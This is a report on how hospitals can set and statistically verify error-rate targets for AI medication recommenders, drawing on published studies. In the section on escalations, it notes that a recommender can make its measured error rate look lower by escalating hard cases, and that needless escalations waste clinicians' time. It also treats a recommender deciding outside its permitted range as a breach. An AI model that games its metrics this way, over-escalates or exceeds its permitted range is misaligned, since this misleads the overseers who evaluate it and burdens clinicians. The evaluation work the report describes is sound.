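Here, harm is what treatment does to a patient without the disease, and benefit is what it does for a patient who has it. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% chance of a dangerous clot, with a harm of 1 and a benefit of 9. The threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so all of them should get the drug. About 800 will turn out not to have needed it, for a total harm of 800 units. If nobody gets the drug, only about 200 decisions turn out wrong, but those patients lose 1,800 units of benefit. A system tuned to minimize wrong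 decisions would therefore treat nobody, even though that does more harm overall. This is another reason to have experts judge each recommendation by what was in the record at the time, since they wouldn't count a justified precaution as an error.

Telling a model that one mistake is worse than another may not be enough to make it adjust its answers correctly. Liu and colleagues gave four open-weight models descriptions of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. They told the models how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, using 11 ratios and three phrasings. The answers shifted correctly with the ratio in only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. Newer models may do better than the ones tested, which came from the older Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, but a hospital should test this before relying on such an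 instruction.

Some errors call for a fixed rule rather than a target rate. European railway rules allow three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, calls the code of practice the simplest. If the law prescribes how hard a train must brake and the new train can do it, nothing more needs to be shown. A hospital can likewise run the recommender's output through simple software rules, like the penicillin-allergy check, that block unsafe orders. A baseline target is equivalent to comparison with a similar system, and is better kept for errors that no simple rule can catch.

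### Omissions, escalations and refusals

Omissions were the most common type of error in both EQUIP and PROTECT. The hospital has to add each missing order to both the errors and the total, as the EQUIP researchers did. For example, suppose a recommender proposes 950 orders, of which 40 are wrong, and leaves out 50 that the patients needed. Its error rate is (40 + 50)/(950 + 50), or 9%. Counting only the proposed orders gives 40/950, or 4.2%, which would meet the target for a system better than the baseline.

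*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for AI advice on medical consultations, found that most severe errors were omissions. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. An imaginary adviser that never recommended anything, scored for comparison, had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A hospital should therefore count an AI's failure to give needed advice as an error.

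Some recommenders make several decisions about one patient, such as ordering a kidney test and then setting a dose, and the final answer can be good even if an earlier decision was bad. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), AI judges from three model families reviewed cases that an AI system had worked through step by step. Every judge found a potentially unsafe decision along the way in most of the cases with an acceptable final diagnosis. The judges disagreed about severity, so the exact rates are less certain than this pattern, but the hospital should still count each decision that would take effect, not just the last one.

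Escalation is harder to count because it can be the right thing to do. But if the statistics leave out escalated cases, a supplier can lower the error rate by making the software escalate more often. Suppose a recommender gets 2% of 800 routine cases wrong and 15% of 200 hard ones. That makes 16 + 30 = 46 errors in 1,000 cases, or 4.6%. If it escalates all the hard cases, its measured error rate falls to 2%, even though its advice on the routine cases hasn't improved.

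Whether patients benefit depends on how accurately clinicians handle the cases they take over. If they get 10% of these hard cases wrong, the total falls to 36 errors. If they get 20% wrong, it rises to 56, which is more than if the software had answered those cases itself. The hospital should therefore set the list of eligible cases before the test, then report the share the recommender answered, its error rate on those, and the error rate for all eligible cases, including the ones clinicians finished. It should compare that last rate with the baseline for the whole list.

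A needless escalation isn't a medication error if a clinician makes the right decision in time, but it should have its own limit. Reviewers can sample escalated cases and mark those that the recommender was meant to handle and had enough information to decide. If 20% of 10,000 monthly cases are escalated needlessly and each takes five minutes, clinicians spend about 167 hours a month on them. Clinicians may also start to dismiss escalations if they are frequent, as they do with medication alerts. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* found that they override a large share of those alerts.

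If the recommender declines a case and nobody takes it over, the patient goes without a decision, which counts as an omission. If the recommender decides a case outside its permitted range, the hospital should record a breach even if the dose is right, because the next dose it recommends outside that range may be wrong.

### What reaches the patient

A recommender can have a much lower error rate than doctors and still leave patients no better off, because other people's behaviour changes too. Four quantities determine how many wrong orders get through:

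- a is the recommender's error rate.
- r is the chance that the clinician rejects wrong advice and makes the right decision instead.
- h is the chance that the clinician makes an error despite right advice.
- c is the share of the remaining errors that pharmacists, nurses or other checks intercept.

The share of orders that reach the patient with an error is then

[a(1 − r) + (1 − a)h](1 − c).

With invented values of a = 4%, r = 50%, h = 1% and c = 20%, 400 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and the clinician corrects 200 of them. The clinician also introduces errors into 96 of the 9,600 correct ones. That leaves 296 wrong orders. Later checks catch a fifth of these, so about 237 reach patients, or 2.37%.

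Now suppose doctors working without the recommender get 750 of 10,000 orders wrong and later checks catch 70% of those errors. Then 225 wrong orders, or 2.25% of the total, reach patients. The recommender makes about half as many errors as the doctors, yet patients end up slightly worse off with it because the later checks have weakened.

Nobody can assume that these checks would weaken that much, but there are reasons to worry. In *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, trainee doctors strongly assumed that colleagues would catch their mistakes, and most of those interviewed named the pharmacist as their main defence. Pharmacists could come to rely on software in the same way, and a hospital might cut their hours once it has an AI system. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot, since the clinician has already missed them.

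The comparison depends heavily on how well existing checks work, and the evidence on that conflicts. PROTECT found that staff intercepted only 40% of prescribing errors and the other 60% reached the patient. When the trainees described their own errors in a questionnaire, about 65% said the error hadn't reached the patient. The GMC, which regulates British doctors, reports in its summary of EQUIP, *Causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees*, that staff intercepted almost all prescribing errors.

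Studies of this kind can overstate how often errors are intercepted. In *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, pharmacists intercepted most errors before dispensing, but the denominator included only errors that pharmacists had detected, so it left out any that everyone missed.

The table shows how much this matters. It uses the same 7.5% baseline and recommender figures as above, with 296 wrong orders in 10,000 before later checks. The last column gives the share of wrong orders that later checks would have to catch for patients to be no worse off than before. The 95% row represents "almost all".

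| Errors that existing checks catch | Wrong orders reaching patients now | Share to catch with the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 70% | 2.25% | 24% |
| 95% | 0.38% | 87% |

At PROTECT's 40% interception rate, the recommender would be an improvement even if nobody checked its orders after the clinician. At 95%, it would make things worse unless the later checks remained nearly as effective as before. A hospital can't tell which case applies without measuring its own interception rate.

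The formula can also be turned round to give the target. If T is the share of wrong orders that reach patients under existing care, the highest acceptable error rate for the recommender is

a = [T/(1 − c) − h] / (1 − r − h).

With T = 2.25% and the other values unchanged, this gives a limit of 3.7%, so the recommender, at 4%, is slightly over. If its orders take effect without a clinician, r and h are both zero and the limit drops to 2.8%. A requirement to be better by a factor of two or more then follows from the loss of checks, without anyone having to pick a round number. Serious errors need the same calculation done separately, with their own values of r and c.

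The value of r needs particular care, because doctors who are right about 90% of the time may catch fewer than 90% of the software's mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a worked example of 1,000 cases in which clinicians working alone get 95 wrong and the model gets 75 wrong. Both would be wrong in about 7 cases if their errors were independent, but in the example both are wrong in 15, perhaps because some cases are difficult for everyone. Even clinicians who ignored the model completely would then correct at most 60 of its 75 errors, or 80%.

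The numbers are invented, but a hospital can measure its own by recording what clinicians decide before they see the model's advice, then running the model on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues recommend a tighter limit on shared errors where serious harm is possible. They also recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the model, because people who see wrong advice often follow it, which lowers r further.

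Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, uses a similar formula for the errors of a clinician and an AI system together:

R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p),

where R is the chance that the clinician follows the AI, A is the AI's accuracy and p is the clinician's own accuracy. Unlike the formula above, it allows for a clinician who rejects the advice and then makes a different mistake. On the other hand, it assumes that clinicians are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice.

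Even a perfect AI leaves some errors under this formula, because clinicians sometimes overrule it and get the decision wrong. Tajima puts the minimum error rate at 8.6% for experienced staff who are 80% accurate on their own at simple tasks. That number shouldn't be used on a ward, since the data on how far people follow AI came from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates. But the formula still implies a minimum above zero. In the example above, 0.8% of orders would reach patients with an error even if the AI made none, and clinicians would have introduced all of those errors.

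### Is matching clinicians enough?

A common objection is that hospitals already make too many errors for their record to be a good target. In one surgical intensive care unit, 14.12% of medication orders initially contained a prescribing error, according to *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists’ impact on prescribing errors*. With clinical pharmacists on the unit, the rate fell to 5.13% and later to 3.25%. An AI recommender that was wrong 10% of the time would have had a lower error rate than the unit did at first, but about three times its final rate.

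For driverless road transport in France, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) allows an existing system to serve as the reference only if it has run for at least two years with a good record. Showing that a new system matches an unsatisfactory one is not enough to put it into service. A hospital could apply this by taking its baseline from wards that already have pharmacists and modern decision support. If the hospital's own error rate is far above the usual 7% to 9%, it should aim for the rate that better hospitals achieve.

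Others worry instead that if an imperfect recommender would prevent errors, every month spent waiting for a perfect one harms patients. With 10,000 orders a month, cutting the error rate from 7.5% to 4% would prevent 350 wrong orders a month at the prescribing stage, or 4,200 a year. People seem to accept fewer errors from machines than from each other. Lenskjold and colleagues polled 44 staff at a Danish radiology department about readings of knee X-rays for arthritis. On average, they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI. In earlier research, human readers had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases, so they would not have met the limit for AI.

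German surgeons surveyed in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* were stricter about AI that supports treatment decisions, including the use of medicines, than about AI for screening. Patients may care less about who decides. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* found that the error rate and a second check mattered much more to patients than whether a human or an AI made the decision. A dislike of machine errors is therefore a weak reason to hold back a recommender that stays under both ceilings and reduces the errors reaching patients.

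A better reason to treat software differently is that one system can repeat the same mistake across a whole hospital. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* said that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, but a systematic fault in an AI could be catastrophic. Suppose 10,000 patients each face an independent 1% chance of a wrong dose. About 100 will get one, and the number will rarely be above 130. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance the software contains a flaw that gives all of them a wrong dose. The expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

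Repetition also has an advantage, because once somebody finds the flaw, the supplier can fix it everywhere at once, which no training course can do for doctors' mistakes. But an average error rate doesn't distinguish one repeated flaw from many separate mistakes, so the hospital also needs someone with the authority to switch the recommender off. STRMTG similarly considers a purely numerical proof of safety unsuitable for a whole transport system, though it may work for a single function.

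An average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose doctors get 7.5% of orders wrong in every patient group. The recommender gets 3% wrong for most patients but 20% wrong for the one in ten with poor kidney function. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%, which looks like an improvement, but patients with kidney disease face nearly three times as many errors as before. The hospital can set a ceiling for each group it is worried about, or have the recommender escalate everyone in a group where it does badly. The hospital should name these groups in advance and keep the list short. With 40 groups, a few would probably exceed their ceilings by chance, and most would be too small to give a reliable error rate.

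Finally, the baseline can improve, sometimes because of the AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checks clinicians' work and shows a red flag when it detects a likely error. Among clinicians who saw the flags, the share of visits in which the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. In the comparison group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. The flags reflect the tool's judgement rather than an expert's, but the difference suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared.

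A target based on last year's doctors may be too easy by next year if care improves. French law addresses this problem in transport by requiring new systems to take account of advances in the state of the art. A hospital could re-measure its baseline every year or two, ideally on some wards that don't yet use the AI, and lower the target error rate when care improves. It shouldn't raise the target if doctors get worse, since they may be out of practice from relying on the AI.

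## How many reviewed cases show that the target is met

A hospital with a target of 5% might ask experts to review 100 of the recommender's orders and find three errors. The observed rate is 3%, but the true rate, which the experts would find if they could review every order, may still be above 5%. If the hospital approved any recommender with an observed rate below 5%, a recommender with a true rate of 6% would have about a 28% chance of being approved, because it would make four or fewer errors in 100 orders that often.

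### The upper confidence bound

A safer rule is to approve the recommender only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its error rate is below the target. This bound is the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the reviewed cases.

The exact binomial method finds the bound by trying higher and higher true rates until the observed result becomes too unlikely. With three errors in 100 orders, a true rate of 6% is still plausible, because it would produce three or fewer errors 14% of the time. At a true rate of 7.6% the chance falls to 5%, so 7.6% is the bound. In general, for x errors in n orders, the bound is the rate p that solves

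P(x or fewer errors in n orders, if the true rate is p) = 0.05.

A recommender whose true rate is at or above the target then has at most a 5% chance of passing. Larger samples bring the bound closer to the observed rate. The observed rate is about 3% for both 6 errors in 200 orders and 19 in 630, but the bound is 5.8% for the first and 4.4% for the second.

The standard-error method from the baseline audit would give a bound of 5.8% instead of 7.6% for three errors in 100, and a bound of zero for no errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated AI evaluations. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

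Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals contained the true value 95.3% of the time on average, but only 90.8% in the worst case. The exact interval seems the better choice for deciding whether software may order drugs, even if it is slightly too wide.

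### Orders needed for a 5% target

Before the review starts, the hospital needs to know how many orders to include. That depends on the target p₀, the true error rate it expects p₁, the risk it accepts of passing a recommender that is exactly at the target, and the power, which is the chance that a recommender with the expected rate will pass. For a 5% false-pass risk and 80% power, the usual approximation is

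n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

With a target of 5% and an expected rate of 3%, this gives

n = (1.645 × 0.2179 + 0.842 × 0.1706)² / 0.02² ≈ 630 orders.

Under the exact method, the recommender passes if the experts find 22 or fewer errors in those 630 orders, an observed rate of at most 3.5%. With 23 errors, the bound is just over 5%. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* has look-up tables for this kind of test, using both the approximation and the exact method.

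The number of orders needed depends heavily on how far the recommender's true error rate is below the target. The formula gives about 250 orders if that rate is 2% and about 2,740 if it is 4%. Tests of medical devices often have a wider gap between the expected rate and the target. *Long-Term Follow-Up of Left Atrial Appendage Exclusion*, a study of a clip that closes off a pouch in the heart, aimed to show that fewer than 10.5% of patients had major complications. The researchers expected a rate of 5% at most, and 170 patients gave them about 85% power.

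### Serious errors and the rule of three

Serious errors should be much rarer, and a review may find none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n orders is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

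To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders contain a serious error, a hospital therefore needs to review about 3,000 orders and find no serious errors. The exact number is 2,995.

A recommender with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing this test by making at least one serious error in 2,995 orders. To lower that chance, the hospital can plan a larger review that allows one or two serious errors.

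| Serious errors allowed | Orders to review | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% | 39% |

A less strict ceiling needs far fewer orders. About 545 orders with no serious error are enough to show that the recommender meets the 0.55% ceiling derived earlier from the EQUIP figures. The 630 orders reviewed for the overall target would therefore also be enough, if none contains a serious error. One serious error among them would raise the upper bound to about 0.75%.

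### What makes the numbers grow

As in the baseline audit, the hospital needs to review more orders if several come from the same patient. With five orders per patient and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the design effect is 1.4, so the hospital needs about 880 orders instead of 630. Those orders come from only 176 patients, which may mean less work, since reading a patient's record probably takes longer than judging one more order.

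Errors can also cluster by ward. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied prescribing in an Australian children's hospital and used within-ward correlations of 0.04 and 0.06 to plan its samples. If the 630 orders came from eight wards, about 79 from each, and the correlation was 0.04, they would provide only as much information as about 150 independent orders. The hospital can avoid this loss by sampling every ward that will use the recommender, in proportion to the number of orders each ward writes.

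Each claim about an error rate needs a large enough sample of its own. If only 300 of 3,000 reviewed orders are for patients with poor kidney function, finding no serious errors in those 300 shows that the group's rate is below 1%, not that it is below 0.1%. *Protocol for the PINCER trial*, which describes a study of pharmacist support in general practices, gives a separate sample size calculation for each of the study's three main measures. The baseline error rate was 1.9% for giving beta-blockers to people with asthma and 19.8% for failing to check the kidneys of older patients on certain heart drugs.

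Suppose a hospital tests a recommender on ten drug classes, with 630 orders in each, and approves it only if all ten pass. A recommender with a true error rate of 3% in every class would have an 11% chance of approval (0.8¹⁰). Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,230 orders per class, or 12,300 in total. If the hospital instead approved each class that passed, a recommender with a true error rate of exactly 5% in all ten would have a 40% chance of being wrongly approved for at least one.

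The baseline is uncertain too. The audit described earlier found errors in 6% of 2,000 orders, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 7.0%. A hospital that treats 6% as exact could approve a recommender that is worse than its doctors. If the audit and the recommender's test are the same size, a recommender with the same true error rate as the doctors has about a 12% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%. Setting the target at 5%, the lower end of the interval, reduces this risk. But for a recommender with a true error rate of 3%, it roughly doubles the number of orders to review, from 320 to 630.

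### Looking at the results early

Expert review can take months, and people will want to see the results before it ends. Looking early does no harm, but a hospital that stops the review as soon as the results look good gives a bad recommender extra chances to pass. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test will eventually give a positive result even when there is no real effect.

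The same can happen with the rule of three. Suppose a hospital plans to review 3,000 orders. If it finds one serious error, it extends the review to 4,740 orders, where the table allows one error, and if it finds a second, it extends the review to 6,290. Under this procedure, a recommender with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 9% chance of passing. Each row of the table is valid only if the hospital chooses it in advance.

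Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. One of the oldest is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. For the 5% target, the hospital keeps a score that starts at 1. Each correct order multiplies the score by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02, and each wrong order multiplies it by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. The recommender passes if the score reaches 20.

Zhou and colleagues explain this kind of test as a series of bets. The score is how much money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting that the recommender's error rate is below the target. If it isn't, the bets are at best fair to the gambler, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. A recommender that makes no errors passes after 144 orders, and each error raises that number by about 26.

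The hospital can also stop the test and fail the recommender if the score drops to 0.2. A recommender with a true error rate of 3% then has at most a 20% chance of failing. Testing it would take roughly 450 orders on average, compared with 630 in the fixed test, and a recommender with a true error rate of 5% would usually fail in fewer than 300. But the sequential test can take longer than the fixed one. A recommender with 22 errors passes the fixed test at 630 orders but needs about 705 to pass the sequential test.

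A hospital that has planned a fixed test can add early stopping to it. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, calculate at each point how likely the final test is to succeed if the remaining results are no better than the target. Suppose experts have found six errors in the first 400 of 630 orders. The recommender can make up to 16 more errors and still pass. Even if it is wrong 5% of the time from then on, it has about a 93% chance of passing. If the hospital stops once this chance reaches 90%, the overall false-pass risk stays at about 5%.

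Zhou and colleagues' method lets auditors choose the cases they find suspicious, and they can sometimes reach firm conclusions after as few as 20. This is a good way to find a weakness, but a hand-picked sample of orders can't show that the average error rate is below 5%, even with a sequential test.

### Past and present comparisons

The comparisons so far have been between the recommender and a fixed error rate from the past. The main advantage of a fixed target is that it requires fewer orders. Showing that a recommender with a true rate of 3% is better than doctors with a true rate of 5%, when neither rate is known, takes about 1,180 orders in each group. That is about 2,360 in total, nearly four times the 630 needed for a fixed target. The group size follows from the standard two-group formula, given for example in *Optimizing antibiotic prescribing for acutely ill children in primary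 care*.

But a fixed number becomes too lenient if doctors improve, and larger samples don't fix this. *Evaluation by simulation of clinical trial designs for evaluation of treatment* describes the same problem in simulated drug trials during an outbreak. When survival without the drug was 75% but the researchers assumed 50%, trials without a control group were more likely than controlled ones to conclude that a useless drug worked.

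Patients can also differ between the two periods. In Westbrook and colleagues' trial, wards switched from paper to electronic prescribing in random order over 11 weeks. Pharmacists found 14.5 errors per 100 orders on paper and 17.6 in the first 70 days of the new system, an apparent increase of about 20%. But patients in the paper period were younger on average. Adjusting for age, date and ward reduced the increase to 5%, with a 95% interval from an 8% fall to a 21% rise.

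A year later, the adjusted error rate was 36% lower than when the wards used paper. By then every ward in the study had switched, so the researchers had no concurrent comparison and couldn't rule out other causes.

Drug regulators generally prefer concurrent controls. Draft guidance from the UK's medicines regulator, MHRA (2025), is more open to outside controls where a randomised trial would be unethical or impractical, or where the expected effect is large enough to outweigh possible bias. Few AI recommenders will meet these conditions, because a hospital can run one alongside its doctors without showing them its recommendations, then have experts judge the recommendations and the doctors' decisions for the same patients.

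This pairing also saves work. If the doctor and the recommender are both wrong on the same 1% of orders, detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 3% takes about 930 pairs, and a reviewer needs to read each patient's record only once. But a silent run can't show how doctors respond to the advice. To learn that, the hospital has to let some doctors use the recommender while others work without it.

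### What simulated orders can show

*Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* describes a small concurrent comparison at a London hospital trust. The tool, Touchdose, calculates a dose from the drug, the reason for prescribing it and the patient's details. Twenty doctors and four pharmacists each wrote ten orders for imaginary patients, five with the tool and five with their usual resources, in random order. They made errors in 34 of 120 orders without the tool and 8 of 120 with it.

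The odds of an error were 82% lower with the tool (95% interval 59% to 92%), which is good evidence that it helped with these tasks. An earlier American simulation of a similar prototype had much the same result. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* gives its error rates as 5.5% with the prototype and 29.7% with two commercial systems.

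The London trial is much weaker evidence that the tool meets an error-rate target. Eight errors in 120 orders is 6.7%, but the upper confidence bound is 11.7% even if the orders were independent. The rate also depends on which cases the researchers wrote. They chose less common drugs so that people would have to look up and calculate doses, which probably helps explain why 28% of orders without the tool were wrong, compared with the usual 7% to 9% on adult wards. Within the trial, the error rate was 22.5% in one set of scenarios and 12.5% in the other. The 6.7% result therefore doesn't show that the tool beats a ward baseline of 7.5%, because the trial's orders differed from those on a ward.

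Simulation lets researchers give every prescriber the same kind of cases, with known right answers, and include dangerous situations that rarely occur on a ward. They can also trace each mistake to its source. In five of the eight wrong orders with the tool, the prescriber had missed something about the patient in the written scenario. Only one dose error arose in the tool's part of the process.

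The scenarios gave prescribers the patient's weight on paper. One participant said the weights in the hospital's real records were often "massively wrong". A recommender that takes the weight from the record could give the wrong dose even if it calculated correctly, and a test with made-up patients wouldn't reveal the error.

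## Error rates measured so far for AI medication and treatment advice

Researchers have tested AI treatment advice on patient records, in working clinics and with exam questions. None of the main studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often an AI recommender gets an order wrong on an ordinary ward, which is the number a hospital most needs. A study of medication reviews in England's National Health Service (NHS) perhaps comes closest, but its error rate could be 4% or 53%, depending on what counts as correct.

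### What counts as a correct review

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They gave it the coded health records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to find medication safety problems and propose what to do about them. The model had no access to drug references or guidelines. In October and November 2025, a clinician with expertise in medication safety judged its output for 277 patients.

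The clinician found a significant problem in 206 of the patients, and the system had flagged all of them. It raised false alarms for 12 of the other 71. It identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206. For the other 85, it missed a real problem or reported wrong problems alongside real ones. Among the 121, its proposed action was fully right for 71 patients, partly right for 46 and wrong for 4.

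These counts give four different error rates, each using a stricter definition than the one above it.

| What counts as an error | Patients with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking that a patient has a problem, or raising a false alarm | 12 | 4.3% |
| The above, or getting any of the problems wrong | 97 | 35.0% |
| The above, or proposing a wrong action | 101 | 36.5% |
| The above, or proposing an action that is only partly right | 147 | 53.1% |

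The 4.3% figure might be good enough for software that only flags patients for a pharmacist to review. If the system's changes took effect without a clinician's involvement, the hospital should start from 53.1%, though some partly right actions may have only minor faults.

None of these rates applies to NHS patients in general, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. About a third of the patients they selected met a standard indicator of risky prescribing, compared with 4% of the population they drew from. The output was fully right for 83% of patients without a problem but only 34% of those with one. If one patient in five had a problem and those percentages stayed the same, the strictest error rate would fall from 53% to 27%.

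On the other hand, the clinician saw the system's output before judging each case, which probably made the results look better. The researchers ran the system ten times on each patient and found that its answers often changed. From these runs, they estimated that a fresh run would agree with the clinician about whether there was a problem in 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician had seen. They interpret the gap as a sign that the output influenced the clinician. A blinded review, like the one in the baseline audit, would avoid this influence.

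Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors, such as misidentifying what a brand of heart tablet contained. More often the system misread the patient's situation. One woman had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug. The system took the second prescription for a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, but her doctor had intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. In another case, it recommended restarting several heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier. The records contained no free-text notes, so a system that could read a doctor's reasons might avoid some of these mistakes.

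### How serious the errors were

Normand and colleagues also had a clinician judge what would happen if someone followed the faulty recommendations without checking them. About 48% would do no harm and 44% mild harm. Roughly a dozen would do moderate harm, and one might do severe harm. That one recommended stopping the heart drug verapamil immediately, even though it was controlling the patient's heart rate. The moderate category included permanent harm, so some of those dozen could also be serious errors. The rate of serious errors was therefore between 0.4% and about 5% of patients.

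That rate is per patient, whereas the 0.55% ceiling derived earlier from the EQUIP study is per order. The difference in units alone could account for the whole gap between the two figures, because a patient may have many orders. If a patient takes ten drugs and each order has an independent 0.55% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error is 5.4%.

The latest version of *First, do NOHARM*, from July 2026, measures severe errors in more detail. It adapts 100 basic cases from questions that doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024, and adds 1,000 variants with changes to details that shouldn't affect the advice. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources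 before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe errors. AMBOSS reports that its own tool, LiSA, had the lowest rate, at 2.9% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An omission could count as severe only in the 37% of cases where recommending nothing was dangerous. If all of a system's severe errors were omissions, a severe-error rate of 2.9% would mean failing in about 8% of those cases, and the highest rate, 24.6%, would mean failing in two-thirds of them.

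Some of these omissions may be less serious than they sound. An automated grader compared each answer with the list of actions and often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The severe-error rate covers tests, referrals and procedures as well as drugs, so it isn't a medication error rate. The researchers warn against reading it as the rate of harm in real care.

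### Doctors and pharmacists on the same cases

NOHARM also tested 101 US doctors in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. In April 2026, each doctor wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The order varied, and the automated grader scored the doctors' plans the same way as the models' answers.

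Doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than leading models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. Adding all of its suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the model achieved.

A hospital could learn a lot from this design because people and software answered the same questions under the same rules. But the main result is a score that combines correctness and completeness and weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one, so it can't be read as an error rate. The doctors were also answering the kind of question that generalists had referred to specialists. A hospital that wanted AI to replace the specialist's reply would need to know how often specialists' replies are wrong.

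Pharmacists are the natural comparison for software that checks prescriptions. In *HUMAN-LEVEL AND BEYOND*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models released between November 2024 and May 2025 on questions about prescription review. They also gave 27 pharmacists from three hospitals a 100-question version. The best models matched or beat the pharmacists on some tasks. In a 2024 comparison that Yang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 scored 5.23 on prescription review and licensed pharmacists scored 9.90, though that comparison used different questions from the 2025 test.

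The pharmacists had two hours and no books, but at work they can look up a dose or phone the prescriber. The questions came from training textbooks, so someone had already picked out the relevant facts. On a ward, the most important fact may be an old kidney test result that is hard to find in the record, or it may be missing from the record. A model could do very well on these questions and still have a high error rate on hospital orders.

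*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a test with 40 written cases from 16 specialties, containing 91 prescribing errors. Pharmacists working with a language model did best, finding 61% of the errors. For errors that could cause serious harm, their accuracy was 1.5 times that of pharmacists alone. About 57% of the problems they flagged were real. At those rates, they would find about 56 of the 91 errors, miss 35 and raise roughly 42 false alarms.

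The best hospital comparison for the 61% is the interception rate, which was 40% in PROTECT. The written cases don't show that a pharmacist with AI would exceed 40% on a ward, because the cases averaged more than two errors each and the pharmacists presumably knew to look for errors. Where most orders are correct, a larger share of the warnings would probably be false.

### Clinicians using AI in working clinics

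The largest studies of AI advice in everyday care come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and work without a doctor present. Penda's AI Consult, the red-flag tool mentioned earlier, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and can show a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

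*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by researchers from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool between January and April 2025. OpenAI funded the study, and the tool used its GPT-4o model. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without.

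The relative reductions hide how common the errors were. The researchers report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits with AI, which is a fall of 7.2 percentage points. If 7.2 points is a 12.7% reduction, the original rate must have been

7.2 / 0.127 ≈ 57% of visits,

and the rate with AI about 49%. The same calculation for diagnosis gives a fall from about 35% to 29%.

The 57% rate at Penda can't be used to judge how careful its clinicians are compared with the doctors in PROTECT, because the Penda raters judged whole visits and counted referrals, patient education and follow-up instructions as treatment, as well as drugs. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. The 13% reduction may not carry over to a hospital, where it would lower a baseline of 7.5% to 6.5%. Even at Penda, treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which could be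 due to chance. The reduction grew after managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved.

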